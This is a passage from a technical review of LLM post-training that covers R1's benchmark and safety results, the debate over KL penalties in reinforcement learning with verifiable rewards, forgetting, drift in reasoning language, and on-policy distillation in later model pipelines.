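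The supervised data probably matters too. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already followed instructions well, on the 800,000 examples it had used for Dev3, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) measured a fall on IF-Eval from 90.4 to 78.7. The same examples had raised DeepSeek-V3-Base from 58.6 to 78.1. The two models differ in size and design, and the similarity of their final scores may be partly a coincidence. But it suggests that fine-tuning on this dataset brings a model to about the same level of instruction following, wherever it started. The final reinforcement learning stage then raised R1's score by about five points.

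A total score can also hide losses on particular kinds of instruction, as *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found with Qwen3 and Tencent's Hunyuan models. IF-Eval checks only the final answer, but a user may also want to control the reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the language, format and length of the reasoning on several open models, including R1. The best model complied in fewer than 25% of its traces, and compliance fell on harder problems. R1's low compliance is unsurprising, because its helpfulness reward did not score the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* likewise found that R1 struggled to keep to a token budget set in the prompt.

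### Factual accuracy and hallucination

Outside tests confirm R1's advantage over V3 on SimpleQA but give conflicting results on whether it makes things up less often. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of 28.5% for R1 against 23.8% for V3 on SimpleQA, and 79.0% against 76.8% on TriviaQA, another factual question set. Three other models trained with a cold start and then reinforcement learning also beat their non-reasoning counterparts. Models trained only by SFT lost accuracy on average, and those trained only by reinforcement learning mostly did too. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a small model trained only by reinforcement learning, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

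Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline protects factual accuracy. But the finished models they compared also differed in size, data and developer, so the number of stages is only one possible cause. R1-Zero, which they did not test, doesn't fit the pattern. It had no cold start, yet in DeepSeek's tests it beat its base model on SimpleQA and matched R1.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports the opposite result, finding far more hallucination on three benchmarks after reasoning training. R1 and V3 were one of the pairs it compared. It measured the share of untruthful answers, which can rise along with accuracy. For example, one model might answer 25 of 100 questions correctly and 35 wrongly, and decline the other 40. If a second model answers 30 correctly and 60 wrongly, and declines 10, it is more accurate but also gives more untruthful answers. The two findings could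 therefore be consistent if reasoning training makes models decline fewer questions, though the choice of questions could also explain the difference.

### Safety

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was less safe than V3 when it ran without external safeguards. On 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3.

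DeepSeek's online service adds a filter that looks for risky keywords in the user's request and sends any match to V3 for review. With the filter, R1's unsafe rate fell to 8.5% on the plain questions and 4.3% with jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it alone doesn't have this protection.

DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, and says that R1 is consistently strong in other areas of safety. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gives reason to doubt this. It tested the models on 200 HarmBench requests from six categories that did not include copyright, and an automatic classifier still flagged 30.0% of R1's responses as harmful, against 18.0% of V3's. The widest gap was on chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where the classifier flagged 13 of R1's 28 responses (46.4%) and 1 of V3's 28 (3.6%), a large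 difference in a small sample.

The short safety training is one possible cause. DeepSeek gives no safety scores for Dev3, so the last stage may have narrowed the gap to V3 or made little difference. Reasoning training doesn't have to leave a model less safe, though. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared later versions of the two models, R1-0528 and V3-0324. Harmful requests succeeded about equally often (30.0% for R1 and 30.8% for V3), but jailbreaks succeeded less often against R1 (39.6%) than against V3 (66.7%).

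## Training without the reference model, 2025

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty in R1's reinforcement learning, though a very weak one with a moving reference. Within two months of R1's release, several open projects had removed the penalty by setting the KL coefficient to zero, arguing that a model learning from a reliable answer check doesn't need it. Other developers kept it because they found it useful in long runs. The penalty also arguably measures the wrong thing, because it tracks how far the model has moved on the training questions, and a model can stay close on those while its reasoning becomes harder to read or its other skills decline.

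### Why the open projects dropped it

*DAPO* (2025) describes a reasoning training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in March 2025. The team dropped the KL penalty because they considered it unnecessary for this kind of training. They argued that RLHF adjusts a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the starting model, whereas learning to write long chains of thought can move it far away. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% in DeepSeek's run from the same base model.

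The need for large changes is a good reason to avoid a strong KL penalty, but some changes are unwanted, such as R1-Zero's language mixing.

The French company Mistral argued on more practical grounds in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its reasoning models, that the policy diverges substantially under GRPO with or without a KL penalty, so the compute used for a reference model is unjustified. This is a fair objection to a penalty too weak to keep the policy close to the reference model, but it leaves open whether a stronger penalty would be worth the compute.

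Keeping a reference model mainly requires extra memory. At two bytes per parameter, a reference copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. The copy must also process every sampled response once to supply its token probabilities, but this probably adds little time. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a new reward that required one extra pass of this kind. Training time for 200 steps still fell slightly, from 48.1 to 46.6 GPU hours, because the reward shortened the answers.

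*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the best theoretical reason for dropping the KL penalty, which is that a policy has little room to over-optimise a rule-based reward. A learned reward model is accurate only near the reference model's responses, whereas a rule stays accurate however far the policy moves from them. This argument doesn't apply to stages that use learned preference rewards, such as R1's last one, or to readability, which the rule doesn't measure. The paper sets the KL coefficient to zero throughout, so it has no comparison of its own, and it cites Open-Reasoner-Zero for the possibility that removing the penalty improves performance.

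Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that training can be stable without the KL penalty. They used plain PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no bonus for varied token choices. Reward and answer length rose during training on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their largest model beat DeepSeek's run from the same base model on three benchmarks in a tenth of the steps.

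That comparison is weak evidence about the penalty, because the runs differed in many other ways. The step count is also misleading, because the steps differed in size. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 answers per step, whereas DeepSeek sampled 512. Their 1,200 steps therefore produced about 9.8 million answers, while ten times as many steps of DeepSeek's size would produce 6.1 million.

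The practice of removing the KL penalty spread quickly. By July, *UloRL* (2025), on reinforcement learning with very long outputs, simply followed DAPO in removing it. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied R1-Zero's recipe to a range of open base models, kept the penalty in its objective.

### Limits that remained

Without the KL penalty, PPO and GRPO still clip each update, usually at 1.2 times a token's previous probability. Clipping limits change relative to the policy that generated the latest samples, so small changes can add up over many rounds. A token's probability could rise from 0.0001 to 0.5 in about 47 rounds of 20% increases. A KL penalty would apply to the total change because it compares the model with a fixed reference.

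The DAPO team instead added fixes for specific training problems. In its first experiments, the model's token choices quickly became almost certain, and its answers to some questions became nearly identical. The team attributed this partly to the clipping limit. With the limit at 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty, so rare tokens gain probability slowly. Raising the limit to 1.28 kept the outputs more varied.

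The team also found that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO first averages the loss within each response, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. DAPO gives every token equal weight, which penalizes gibberish in long wrong answers more strongly. But it also reinforces gibberish more strongly when a long response ends with the correct answer.

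A separate deduction for length begins at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. The deduction prevents endless responses without a reference model, but it has no effect on short, muddled ones.

DAPO reports that adding techniques one at a time to plain GRPO raised the AIME score from 30% to 50%. It doesn't list removing the KL penalty as one of these steps, so the results don't show whether the removal helped.

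DAPO and Magistral also discard questions that the model always answers correctly or always answers wrongly. These questions provide no reward signal in GRPO, so a KL penalty, if there is one, is the only thing that changes the model on them, and it pulls the model back towards the reference. Easy questions would therefore give a penalty the most freedom to undo unneeded changes, such as a switch of language that no longer affects the answer. Discarding them removes that opportunity, though the pull would have been slight at a coefficient of 0.001.

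### Direct tests of the coefficient

Han and colleagues directly tested removing the KL penalty by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 500 steps with a KL coefficient of either 0.001 or zero. They repeated the comparison with three rewards: correctness alone, correctness plus a bonus for short answers, and correctness plus their own "self-aligned" reward, which favours text that depends closely on the question. The figures are averages over five mathematics test sets.

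| Reward | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | Length with penalty (tokens) | Length without (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.37 | 53.97 | 763 | 779 |
| Plus bonus for short answers | 52.64 | 52.82 | 572 | 634 |
| Plus self-aligned reward | 54.13 | 53.31 | 602 | 560 |

The model's accuracy was 41.48 before training. Training raised it by about 12 points in every case, and removing the penalty changed it by less than one point. With the correctness reward alone, removing the penalty raised accuracy by 0.60 points. If the two models' answers are treated as independent, the limited number of test questions alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.57. Han and colleagues suggest that each reward has more influence without the penalty, but with a single run per setting and differences this small, the pattern could easily be chance.

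A coefficient of 0.001 hardly restrains the model, so one would expect a small effect. The test therefore supports removing a weak penalty in a short run. Han and colleagues call the penalty critical to preserving the base model's capabilities, but the comparison covers only mathematics, which the training was meant to improve. It can't show whether writing or instruction following declined, and it doesn't measure readability.

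*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared KL penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.04. The weaker penalty gave better scores for classifying images (56.3 against 53.9), answering questions about them (65.8 against 63.6) and locating objects (31.4 against 30.7). The stronger penalty scored slightly higher on a measure of knowledge (57.8 against 57.2).

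The stronger penalty, with a coefficient forty times DeepSeek's, did not keep the text sensible either. For about 200 steps, responses in that run suddenly became much longer and often nonsensical, then returned to normal. There was only one run at each setting, so this doesn't show that the penalty caused the problem.

These tests also use one score per question, which can hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. Dymetman cites growing evidence that RLVR makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts, sometimes below the base model's level. Han and colleagues used only each model's most likely answer, so they could not have seen this reduction.

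A weak KL penalty may not prevent the loss of variety. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. Another passes 98% of the time but produces the same correct output 88% of the time. In this example, the narrower policy scores higher whenever the penalty coefficient is below about 0.064. At 0.001, the five-point gain in accuracy far outweighs the penalty for lost variety.

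### Long runs and the faulty estimate

The main counterexample to removing the KL penalty is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks. They kept the penalty and periodically reset the reference model, as DeepSeek had with R1-Zero. They argued that many projects without a penalty had started from base models, whereas theirs started from a distilled reasoning model. That model already wrote coherent chains of thought, so it had more worth preserving.

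That argument also applies to R1's pipeline, where a penalty towards Dev1 or Dev3 could have helped preserve habits those checkpoints had already learned. Resetting the reference weakens this protection, as it did in R1-Zero's run. ProRL also combined the penalty with several other changes, so its success doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. That success is stronger evidence that a long, productive run can use a penalty with resets than that it needs one.

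GRPO's penalty may also misestimate the KL divergence. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the estimate is unbiased only when the samples come from the current model. Many runs make several updates on each batch, so the later updates use samples from an earlier version of the model.

Suppose the reference model and the model that generated the samples both assign 50% probability to each of two continuations, and later updates change the current model's probabilities to 20% and 80%. The current model's true KL divergence from the reference is 0.19 nats, but GRPO's estimate, averaged over the old samples, is 0.34. Multiplying each sample's term by the ratio of its current probability to its old one gives 0.19.

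DeepSeek made this correction in V3.2, a later 2025 model whose training kept the KL term. It said the uncorrected version could destabilise training when the current model gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. If the reference gives a sampled token a probability of 0.1 and the current model gives it 0.0001, the uncorrected gradient pushes that probability up with a weight of about 1,000, compared with under 7 in the exact gradient. A fault like this might explain the burst of nonsense in the satellite run, although nobody tested that. Some unfavourable results for stronger penalties could reflect a poor estimate of the divergence rather than harm from staying close to the reference.

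DeepSeek reported that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. If so, the many experiments on mathematics alone make removing the penalty look safer than it is in other domains.

### Protecting skills that the training questions don't use

A KL penalty applies only to the prompts in the training set. For prompts $x$ drawn from a set $D$, it charges the model

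$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)\right].$$

If $D$ contains only mathematics problems, the penalty does not measure how differently the two models write a letter or summarise an article. It can protect those skills only indirectly, through the weights that all responses share. A penalty that keeps the weights from changing much during training on mathematics will often limit changes in other responses too, but the formula does not guarantee this.

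The usual alternative is replay, which mixes examples of older tasks into the training. InstructGPT did this with pretraining text, and Ouyang and colleagues compared it with a stronger KL penalty. Raising the KL coefficient, even to a hundred times its usual value, did not fully restore the benchmark scores and lowered the reward considerably, whereas adding pretraining text lowered the reward only a little. These results came from RLHF with a learned reward, so the balance could differ in RLVR, but in both cases replay trains directly on the material the model might otherwise forget.

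Replay has costs of its own. It needs suitable data, and the model can lose any skill that the data omit.

The two methods are related. Suppose a developer applies the KL penalty to general prompts as well as to mathematics, and computes it as KL(reference ‖ model). Minimising the penalty then amounts to SFT on the reference's responses to those prompts. Because the reference is an earlier version of the model, the model is trained to repeat its own earlier behaviour.

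*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) takes a similar approach to preventing the loss of variety. It uses one set of questions for exploration with rewards and another to measure divergence from the base model. One version puts the base model first in the KL divergence, so the penalty becomes large if the trained model stops producing what the base model produced. Another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with an equal mixture of the two and is at most about 0.69 nats.

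A divergence penalty with the base model as its first argument makes most sense on tasks that the base model already does well. If the base model solves a problem 15% of the time, it also penalises the trained model for giving up the 85% of responses that were wrong.

### How much reinforcement learning forgets

A KL penalty meant to preserve old skills is worth using only if the model would otherwise lose them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model trained with GRPO and no KL term may lose very little. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, with a pass/fail reward. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either GRPO or SFT.

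The language models were tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and IF-Eval. Under reinforcement learning, these scores hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar results on the new task only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores.

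They attribute the reduced forgetting to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own samples. To test this, they compared four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO trains the model on its own right and wrong answers, while a simpler method uses only its own right answers. SFT uses right answers from elsewhere, and a fourth method uses both right and wrong answers from elsewhere. The model forgot less with the two methods that used its own samples, and training on wrong answers made little difference. Lai and colleagues, working at the same time, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but attributed this to training on wrong answers.

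Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measure that predicts forgetting. Running many experiments on large models would have been too expensive, so they used a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as an answer for an image of an even digit, and measured what it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original network on the digit task predicted this forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Lambert's figure comes from this toy experiment; for the language models, R² was 0.71.

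In the toy experiment, the best predictor was the KL divergence with the original model as the first argument. The reverse order, which a standard KL penalty uses, gave an R² of 0.93, so the penalty limits a quantity that predicts nearly as well. Changes in the network's weights gave an R² of 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in its internal activations gave 0.52 to 0.55.

This result partly answers the objection that the penalty covers only the training prompts, because divergence on the new task predicted damage to old ones in these experiments. The toy task also suggests that the link is causal. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the original network's outputs, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training guided by KL divergence can therefore protect old skills without an explicit penalty.

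These results also suggest most strongly that a penalty is unnecessary, because GRPO forgot little without one. But the runs were much smaller than R1-Zero's, and the researchers say the relationship is untested at the largest scales. R1-Zero was trained with a weak penalty and still ended 12 points below its base model on IF-Eval. Its rigid template may explain part of the drop, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning preserves every skill over 10,400 steps.

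### Why closeness does not secure readability

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward ends at the policy closest to the starting one among those that always pass. If that held in practice, training without a KL penalty would produce the starting model filtered to its correct traces, and those traces would keep their original mix of languages.

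The proof treats training as repeatedly selecting the correct samples and then finding the policy that best fits them. Ordinary training takes small gradient steps, which can lead to a different policy. In the earlier example with three adjustable scores, correct traces were either readable or mixed, and gradient ascent left very little of whichever kind started out rarer.

Either way, when 99% of traces pass, the policy is 1.99 nats from its starting point and has almost no readable traces. The closest policy with the same pass rate keeps its original share of readable traces and is 1.82 nats away, a difference of 0.17 nats. During reinforcement learning, a policy can therefore stay close enough to its starting point to preserve benchmark scores and still lose its readable reasoning, because a change of style can require little divergence.

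A KL penalty limits the policy's total divergence from the reference model. If training ends with a penalised score no lower than the reference model's, the divergence is at most $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, because a pass/fail reward can rise by at most 1. The limit is 25 nats per response at a coefficient of 0.04 and 1,000 at 0.001. If the reference model gives each switch of language a probability of 1 in 20,000, a policy that always makes the switch adds about 10 nats each time. The 25-nat limit therefore allows two such switches in a response, and the 1,000-nat limit allows a hundred. If the reference model is updated during training, the limit starts again at each update.

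Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine the same problem without a penalty. They define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model. They prove that training with a reward for correct answers permits unlimited drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the chain of thought, whereas drift under SFT on a fixed dataset has an upper limit. The first result doesn't show that a typical run will drift far.

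They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning may reduce performance. But their measure of drift counts more than lost readability, which weakens the result as an argument against anchoring models to readable language. For example, if people answer a question correctly 15% of the time and training raises a model's accuracy to 90%, the model's drift is 1.55 nats even if its correct traces have the same relative frequencies as people's correct traces, and its incorrect traces the same as people's incorrect ones. At 99% accuracy the drift is 3.49 nats, and at 99.9% it is 5.45. All of this drift comes from making fewer human mistakes, and every trace is still one that a person might write.

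Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come from the answers alone, and that they haven't shown how steep the trade-off is in practice. They argue that on problems people rarely solve, a model with unchanged human reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong arguments. But even on a hard problem, some people find a correct and readable argument, and training could make such arguments more common. A cap on total divergence would limit both that improvement and the loss of readability. A reward or filter for readable text can be more selective if it measures what a reader needs.

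## Later pipelines and distillation, 2025 to 2026

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in much the same order as R1, with a cold start, reinforcement learning on reasoning, further SFT and a final round of general reinforcement learning. Within a year, several developers had replaced the second half of that pipeline. They trained a separate model for each skill, then combined the skills through on-policy distillation, in which a new model writes its own responses and a teacher model scores every token. This method also minimises a KL divergence from a reference model, but the reference is a teacher that already has the desired skill.

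### Qwen3's four stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter filter for cold-start data than the one DeepSeek published. Alibaba sampled solutions from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, and discarded those with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guessing, unsuitable changes of language or style, or a summary that contradicted the reasoning. It kept the dataset small and the training short to leave room for reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning.

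The reinforcement learning used GRPO on only 3,995 problems. Over 170 steps, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Alibaba says it kept the model's entropy (the variety of its token choices) stable or slowly rising, and it doesn't mention a KL penalty in its account of this stage.

In the third stage, Alibaba fine-tuned the reasoning model, whereas DeepSeek had gone back to the base model. This was meant to add a mode that answers without a chain of thought, which users can select with a flag in their request. To preserve the model's reasoning ability, Alibaba included the model's own solutions that had passed rejection sampling. The examples without reasoning covered tasks such as writing, translation, coding and following instructions. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards from rules, a judge model that compared responses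 with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

Alibaba tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are its scores with reasoning switched on:

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After merging the modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
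| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 (American school mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

General skills improved greatly, while mathematics and programming scores fell at both stages. Alibaba suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities, and says it accepted this to make the model more versatile. Alibaba averages 64 attempts at each of AIME's 30 questions, so chance variation between attempts gives the 2.4-point fall a standard error of at most about 1.2 points. The fall is probably real for this model, though another training run might not repeat it.

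A KL penalty in the last stage could not have undone most of that loss, because its natural reference would have been the model at the start of the stage, which had already dropped to 81.9. Recovering the 83.8 would have required a reference from before the modes were merged. Alibaba later released at least one reasoning-only Qwen3 model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has no switch between modes according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

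### Training specialists separately

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this kind of trade-off a "see-saw" effect and describes a pipeline that Xiaomi built to avoid it. After SFT, Xiaomi ran separate reinforcement learning for skills such as web search, programming, tool use, mathematics and safety. Each run produced a specialist, and it didn't matter if that specialist got worse at other things. Xiaomi then trained one student on prompts from all the domains, and the teacher for each prompt's domain scored what the student wrote. Besides the specialists, the teachers included SFT models and a copy of the student from before this stage.

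Zhipu AI kept its stages in sequence for *GLM-5* (2026), with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks (long jobs that involve using tools), then on general requests. It removed the KL term from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement. Because each stage could erode what earlier ones had taught, Zhipu finished with on-policy distillation, which brought back a KL divergence, measured from the final checkpoints of earlier stages. These checkpoints served as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set.

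In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek similarly replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, after training specialists with SFT and then GRPO. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as the standard approach. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, however, places MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) closer to R1, because its developers fine-tuned a model on the traces of three specialists and then ran more reinforcement learning.

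### How on-policy distillation works

The student first writes a response. The teacher then processes that response and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, given the student's text up to that point. The score of token $y_t$ is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

$$s_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\,|\,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\,|\,y_{<t})}.$$

A token gets a positive score if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and training makes high-scoring tokens more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This method also corrects the student in situations created by its own mistakes, whereas SFT on the teacher's responses would show it only situations that occur in those responses.

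Summed over a response and averaged over the student's samples, these scores equal minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, in the same reverse direction as a KL penalty. The two objectives can be written side by side:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$J_{\text{distill}}(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T).$$

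Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty becomes on-policy distillation when the reward is set to zero, the KL coefficient is set to 1 and the teacher is used as the reference model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, notes that a program that already applies a KL penalty can be switched to distillation by changing the one line that sets the reference model.

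Without a reward, an ordinary KL penalty leaves the student unchanged, because the student starts out identical to its reference. When the reference is a different model, the teacher, the optimum derived earlier becomes $\pi^*=\pi_T$, so the optimal student is a copy of the teacher.

By default, Xiaomi adds a score for the final outcome, with weight $\alpha$. If that score were the reward itself, the optimal student would be proportional to $\pi_T(y)\,e^{\alpha r(y)}$. With a pass/fail reward and a weight of 1, the optimal student would pass 92% of the time if its teacher passed 80% of the time. This is only a guide, because Xiaomi uses GRPO-style scores, whose scale changes from one group of samples to the next. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists by optimizing the divergence alone, with no task reward.

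Thinking Machines Lab also simplifies the gradient by scoring each token only on the divergence at that token, ignoring its effect on what the student generates next. This doesn't change the optimum if the student can match its teacher everywhere, but a weaker student may converge to a different solution.

### An example with one token

Suppose the student is partway through an English trace and about to draw a conclusion. For simplicity, it has only three possible next words.

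| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "therefore" | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| The Chinese word for "therefore" | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |
| "wait" | 0.20 | 0.39 | +0.67 |

The student diverges from the teacher by 0.80 nats at this point, almost entirely because of the Chinese word. Training makes that word much less likely, and makes "therefore" or a pause to recheck more likely.

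A pass/fail reward would not single out the Chinese word, because GRPO gives every token in a trace the same score. A KL penalty towards the student's starting point would have no effect at first, and would later penalize any move away from the student's initial 30% chance of switching language.

Once the student has switched, the teacher may also expect more Chinese, so the words that follow may receive little penalty. Thinking Machines Lab shows a similar pattern in a real response to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The tokens that began a wrong line of thought received the heaviest penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost none because it was predictable from the preceding text.

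The score of a single sampled token is a noisy estimate of the divergence. In the example, it takes one of three values, which average −0.80. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4, which has more than ten teachers, compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary to get a more faithful estimate. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a version that requires less computation because it uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest into one category. This version also reverses the divergence, putting the teacher first, but still trains on text that the student writes.

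### Recovering a lost skill

Thinking Machines Lab tested whether distillation could restore a skill that further training had damaged. To build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, then measured the model's knowledge of the documents and its score on IF-Eval.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
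| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat examples were a form of replay, since Qwen3-8B had written the responses. They prevented most of the damage, but no mixture of documents and chat preserved the original IF-Eval score. Thinking Machines Lab then distilled the 70/30 model on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This recovered four of the six points lost on IF-Eval, and the model's knowledge of the documents also improved.

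The teacher here was the starting model, the same reference a fixed KL penalty would have used. A KL divergence from the starting model can therefore restore a skill if that model had the skill and the training prompts call for it, but neither condition held for R1-Zero.

The size of the recovery is less certain. IF-Eval has about 540 prompts, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a rise from 79% to 83% could be partly due to chance. The published distillation result also starts from the mildly damaged model rather than the version that had dropped to 45%, which would have been a harder test.

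Thinking Machines Lab also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unedited responses. This should on average have changed nothing, but the model's IF-Eval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each batch differs slightly, by chance, from the model's typical output, so the first updates shift the model a little. The data then no longer comes from the current model, and the errors build up. On-policy distillation corrects such errors because the student keeps generating new samples while the teacher stays fixed. The same problem might have contributed to Qwen3's small losses in mathematics when Alibaba fine-tuned it partly on its own solutions, although Alibaba did not test this.

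### Comparisons with reinforcement learning and SFT

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the clearest published comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter model that it had already fine-tuned on responses from larger Qwen3 models, then trained it further on mathematics and programming with one method or the other.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
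|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' responses | 55.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the compute, though the 1,800 GPU hours don't include training the teacher. Alibaba also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning. That increase is one extra problem on a 30-question test. The same measure on AIME 2025 also rose by one problem, so the evidence for a general claim is weak.

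Thinking Machines Lab compared distillation with more SFT. It trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 teacher-written examples, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and then reached 70% with about 150 steps of distillation. By extending a trend well past the data, it estimated that SFT alone would have needed about two million examples to reach 70%, using 9 to 30 times more compute than distillation.

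In another experiment, the lab first trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled that model back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, not counting the reinforcement learning needed to produce the teacher. According to the lab, distillation was faster because it only has to copy strategies that work, whereas most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for them.

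Reinforcement learning can also come after distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on a small model from Meta, reports that distilling from the larger Muse Spark between SFT and reinforcement learning consistently gave better final results than going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. The extra stage also let the small model learn from a much stronger one, so the benefit may come as much from the teacher as from the method. The order of stages can also be given too much credit. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes an ordinary training procedure and attributes essentially all of its model's gains to training data that was larger, more varied and easier to check.

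### How much survives the merger

Xiaomi claims that its method keeps the best teacher's peak performance in every domain. Xiaomi's own scores support this for mathematics and programming, but not for all other domains.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (American school mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL specialist) | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL specialist) | 83.2 |
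| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL specialist) | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT model) | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (student itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (student itself) | 86.2 |

On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher. On creative writing it fell by 3.9 points, even though its best available teacher was an earlier version of itself. Distillation from such a teacher amounts to an ordinary KL penalty towards a fixed reference, and the table suggests that this penalty constrained the student only weakly. Training in other domains may have changed the student's writing, since all domains share the same weights. However, the score on hard prompts rose by about as much as the score on creative writing fell, so both changes may be mostly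 noise in the judging.

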